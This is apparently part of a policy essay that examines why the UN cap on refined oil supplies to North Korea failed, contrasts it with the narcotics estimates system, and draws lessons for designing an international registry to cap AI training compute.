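Refined fuels differ in density, so no single rate converts tons to barrels exactly. The UN Panel of Experts (2020), which monitored the sanctions for the committee, listed approximate rates from 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for gasoline, with an industry average of 8.0. The committee could not agree on a rate, so its secretary could not work out what percentage of the cap the suppliers had used.

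*Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council resolutions* (Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, 2020) gives the declared supply for 2019 as 56,207 tons. The table shows this figure converted at each rate.

| Rate, in barrels per ton | Declared supply in 2019, in barrels | Share of the cap | Last notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (residual fuel oil) | 359,724 | 71.9% | None |
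| 7.62 (crude oil) | 428,243 | 85.6% | 75% |
| 8.0 (industry average) | 449,655 | 89.9% | 75% |
| 8.4 (gasoline) | 472,138 | 94.4% | 90% |

Which warnings states should have received depends on the conversion rate, but even at the highest rate, the declared supply falls just short of the level that triggers the order to stop. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña point out that the declared supply stayed under the cap at any plausible rate from 2018 to August 2020, but they still conclude that China and Russia used the dispute to keep the secretary from ever announcing that the cap had been reached. Neither country proposed a rate of its own or explained why it couldn't report in barrels, although their energy companies use standard conversions.

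China's mission to the UN answered that the resolution did not specify a unit and that the conversion raised complicated technical issues. Fuels do differ in density, but a list of conversion rates by product accounts for that, and the committee agreed on one in January 2021. According to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate that can help squeeze North Korean nuke program*, the rates cover five types of product, with a "product basket" rate for reports that don't name the fuel, and the UN also converted the earlier reports. If a default rate like this is an average, the supplier of a light fuel can lower its recorded total by leaving the product unnamed, so a compute registry should count unidentified chips at the highest rate on its list.

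Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied to North Korea in 2021* gives the figures converted to barrels. The 2019 total is 466,783 barrels, or 93 percent of the cap. The 2018 total, 401,054 barrels, does not match the 41,459 tons that Talmon and Dickmann-Peña give for that year. Together, the two figures would imply 9.7 barrels per ton, which is too high even for gasoline. The 2018 tonnage was probably incomplete. If so, it was still missing some deliveries in 2020, when it looked final.

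### Deliveries that nobody reported

Most of the oil seems to have arrived unreported. North Korean tankers took on oil from other ships at sea, and in 2019 larger foreign-flagged tankers sailed directly to the port of Nampo much more often than before. The United States tracked the tankers with satellite images and other data and estimated their cargo from the size of each ship.

A confidential US report described by Customs Today estimated these deliveries at 759,793 barrels or more by 30 May 2018, based on 89 port calls. NK News gives the upper estimate as 1,367,628 barrels. The UN Panel of Experts published US estimates for 2019, and its 2021 report included a similar estimate for 2020 from an unnamed state. For 2021, NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports* reports an estimate that fifty states endorsed.

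| Year | Barrels declared to the committee | Estimates by other states |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 401,054 | 759,793 to 1,367,628 barrels by the end of May |
| 2019 | 466,783 | Almost 3 to almost 8 times the cap by the end of October |
| 2020 | 148,780 | More than 3 to more than 8 times the cap by the end of September |
| 2021 | 91,909 | At least 525,000 barrels |

The ranges are wide because outside observers did not know how full the ships were. For 2020, the low estimate assumes they carried 33 percent of their capacity and the high estimate assumes 90 percent. Estimates of training compute from chip-hours have the same weakness when utilisation is unknown.

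These figures came from governments that wanted the sanctions enforced, and China and Russia disputed them. When 43 states reported 56 unlawful shipments in July 2020, they supplied satellite images for only 20, and China and Russia replied that this was too little evidence. That is a fair objection to any exact total, but it is much less convincing as an argument that the cap held in 2020. The 121 shipments in that year's estimate would have stayed within 500,000 barrels only if the tankers had arrived about nine-tenths empty on average. The 2021 estimate is easier to dispute because its minimum is only 5 percent over the cap.

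The resolution made several states responsible for the same delivery, because it applies to oil that passes through a state's territory, to sales by its nationals and to cargo on ships that fly its flag. In theory, the committee could have counted one shipment three times if three governments had reported it, but in practice each government could leave the report to another. Sierra Leone wrote to the committee in December 2019 about deliveries by five ships under its flag, but the Panel found that the letter had missed the 30-day deadline for every delivery it listed and that at least four of the ships had made others that it left out. A compute registry would avoid both double counting and missed reports by making the company that operates the chips responsible for the report, even if the developer buys the compute through a reseller.

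Some suppliers may not have known who their customer was. The owner of one tanker, the *Infinite Luck*, told the Panel that a North Korean ship had posed as a Chinese one and tricked it into a transfer. The owner had checked only a photograph of the other ship and a signed receipt from it. The Panel did not accept that such paperwork cleared the supplier. Other ships used the registration details of real vessels, and one tanker already blacklisted by the UN operated under a false identity for nearly three years. Renting under four company names, as Developer B did, would take far less effort than disguising a ship.

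### Who could declare the cap reached

In July 2018, the United States asked the committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded the cap and to halt all further supplies. The committee includes all 15 members of the Security Council and decides by consensus, so objections from China and Russia blocked the request. In June 2019, the United States tried again with the support of 25 other states. Russia called a decision premature and China asked for more evidence. The South China Morning Post reports that both again objected before the deadline. The 43 states that wrote in July 2020 were also unsuccessful.

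The resolution's text partly explains the deadlock. The secretary must send the notices when the oil "sold, supplied, or transferred" reaches each percentage, and that phrase seems to include unreported deliveries. But the resolution doesn't say who decides how much unreported oil there was. Once there was a conversion rate, the secretary could add up the states' own reports without anyone's agreement, but would have needed the committee's support to add an estimate that two members rejected.

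Russia argued that exports remained lawful as long as the secretary had sent no notice. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña think this also protected unreported deliveries, because states had to seize ships only for prohibited activities and nothing had formally triggered the ban. That reading seems too generous, because the exemption applies only if the supplying state reports the delivery to the committee. An unreported shipment therefore appears to break the ban whatever the total. A compute licence should state the same rule more plainly, so that any chip-hours a provider fails to report are unlicensed.

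Germany, which chaired the committee in 2019 and 2020, took the conversion dispute to the full Council in November 2020 and publicly accused Russia and China of stalling. The committee settled the rates two months later, but Russia and China still rejected a claim by fifty states that North Korea had passed the cap in 2021.

### Monitoring after the Panel

The Panel could not order anyone to stop, but it collected evidence from many governments, wrote to shipowners and published what it found. Its evidence showed that the declared total could be a poor measure of actual deliveries. For example, its 2021 midterm report noted that states had declared only 4.75 percent of the cap by mid-July, while one state expected North Korea to exceed the cap by the end of the year (UN Panel of Experts, 2021).

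The US representative said the Council had renewed the Panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years, according to the United Nations record of the debate. Russia vetoed the renewal in 2024, and the mandate ended on 30 April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the Panel's work outside the UN.

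The *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, lists two reports so far by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In the first, from May 2025, the team found that supplies of refined oil in 2024 had far exceeded the cap. The second dealt with cyber activity. Some Council members apparently feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate, and Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reports that North Korea has called it illegal. Because the team consists of governments that mostly agree with one another, other governments can dismiss its findings more easily. The committee still had no chair for 2026 when the forecast appeared, because Council members couldn't agree on who should lead their committees.

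The cap is still in force. South Korea's intelligence agency estimates that North Korea imported more than seven times the permitted amount from China and Russia in 2025, the Miami Herald reports. If the estimate is right, North Korea received over 3.5 million barrels and, if imports arrived at a steady rate, would have reached the 95 percent threshold before the end of February.

### How governments count narcotic drugs

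The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs also limits what many exporters may send to one country, and it avoids several of these problems. It covers medicines such as morphine, which hospitals need but which people could divert to illegal use. The International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 experts who serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments, keeps the figures:

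1. Each government sends the Board an annual estimate of how much of each drug the country will need. The Board sets the figure itself for a country that doesn't send one.
2. An importer gets an authorisation from its own government for each shipment.
3. The exporter's government checks that authorisation and the importing country's estimate before it permits the export. It sends a copy of its permit to the importing government.
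4. When the drugs arrive, the importing government writes the quantity it received on the export permit and returns it.
5. Both governments report their imports and exports to the Board every quarter, and the Board compares the two sets of returns.

The import authorisation works much like a reservation. Suppose a country has an estimate of 100 kg of morphine and two exporters each want to send 60 kg. Either shipment alone would fit within the estimate, and the exporters may not know about each other. But both need permission from the same importing government, which can see that only 40 kg remain after it authorises the first shipment.

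Morphine comes as several salts that contain different proportions of the drug, much as fuels differ in density. A kilogram of the common sulfate contains about 750 g of morphine. The Board publishes conversion tables for the salts, and governments report the amount of pure drug, so nobody has to negotiate a conversion rate after shipments begin.

If the returns show that exports of a drug to a country have exceeded the country's estimate, the Board may notify the exporting states. They must then stop authorising exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year, unless the country submits a higher estimate or the exporter's government considers a shipment essential for treating the sick. No exporting or importing state can veto the notice.

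This system's task is easier than the oil cap's because countries propose their own limits and can ask to raise them, and most governments want to prevent diversion. North Korea had no say in the oil cap and had strong reasons to exceed it. The returns omit drugs made and sold illegally. Governments have a month after each quarter to submit their returns, so the Board may not learn of a 1 January shipment until the end of April.

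### Why two reports are better than one

A reader can't tell from a single report how much of the reported quantity is error. If a second party measures the same transfer, the two figures should agree. A difference means that at least one figure is wrong or that some of the oil went missing on the way.

Suppose five countries each ship 50 kg of a drug to the same importing country in one quarter.

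| Shipment | Exporter's return | Importer's return | What the Board can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 kg | 50 kg | The figure is probably right |
| 2 | 50 kg | 40 kg | A wrong figure, or 10 kg lost or stolen |
| 3 | 50 kg | None | A late return, or a shipment that went elsewhere |
| 4 | None | 50 kg | The exporter left it out |
| 5 | None | None | Nothing |

The exporters' returns alone add up to 150 kg and show no problem. When the Board adds the importer's returns, it finds three of the four discrepancies. It can't tell from the figures who made the mistake in the second shipment, but it knows which two governments to ask.

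The comparison can even give a rough idea of how many transfers both sides missed:

total transfers ≈ exporters' count × importers' count ÷ matches

If exporters report 90 transfers, importers report 80, and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 98 different transfers, so about two are missing from both. Statisticians use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

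The estimate depends on the two parties making their errors independently. If an exporter and an importer agree to hide ten shipments, neither list contains them, the remaining entries match, and the estimate is ten too low. A duty on North Korea to report its imports would therefore have done little to enforce the oil cap. It would have exposed honest mistakes by China or Russia, but not deliveries from tankers at sea, because North Korea and the tanker operators both wanted the total to look small.

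A developer and its cloud provider might also both gain from underreporting compute. Matching the developer's ledger with the provider's records, as in the earlier two-week example, is good at finding clerical errors and accounts that only one of them knows about. To find hours that they hide together, the registry needs a figure from someone who doesn't share their interest. The electricity company is one candidate, because it is paid for every unit of power the data centre uses. Its bill can't show how many operations the chips performed, but it would make a few thousand unreported chips hard to explain.

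### Which failures let the oil through

The conversion dispute lasted three years and got a lot of attention, but it explains the least about the cap's failures. These have different causes, and a registry would need a different remedy for each.

| What went wrong | Cause | Effect on the oil cap | Remedy for a compute registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed rate for tonnes until 2021 | Measurement | No percentages, so no warnings at 75 or 90 percent | Write the conversion rates into the licence |
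| Nobody knew how full the tankers were | Measurement | High estimates about 1.8 to 2.7 times the low ones, though even the low ones passed the cap | Charge unmetered chips at full capacity |
| No state reported most deliveries | Missing reports | At least nine-tenths of the estimated supply in 2020 absent from the total | Treat unreported hours as unlicensed, and look for them in other records |
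| China and Russia rejected the estimates | Disagreement over who may declare the cap reached | No order to stop, whatever other states found | Let the registry or an independent body decide |

Even if the committee had fixed the rate in 2017, states would have received a few warnings but no order to stop, because the declared supply never reached 475,000 barrels. The total would have passed that threshold in about early April 2018, even on the lowest US estimate, if states had reported every delivery. The secretary could then have acted on the total alone.

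A power to declare the cap reached would have ended the legal argument and stopped the supplies that China and Russia admitted to. But the transfers between ships at sea already broke the reporting rule and would probably have continued despite the order, so other states would still have had to find and seize the ships.

A registry for a compute cap should therefore handle reported and unreported use separately. When the reported total reaches the cap, the registry should automatically refuse further reservations, without a vote or a chance for providers to object first. Someone has to judge evidence of unreported use, since an estimate from power bills or chip sales could be wrong. An independent body could freeze the remaining balance while it investigates and let the developer appeal afterwards. A national regulator can already have such powers. In an international scheme, the states with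 the largest developers would have to give up their veto before they knew whose run the scheme might stop. Governments accepted something close to that for morphine, but few of them stood to gain from an excess.
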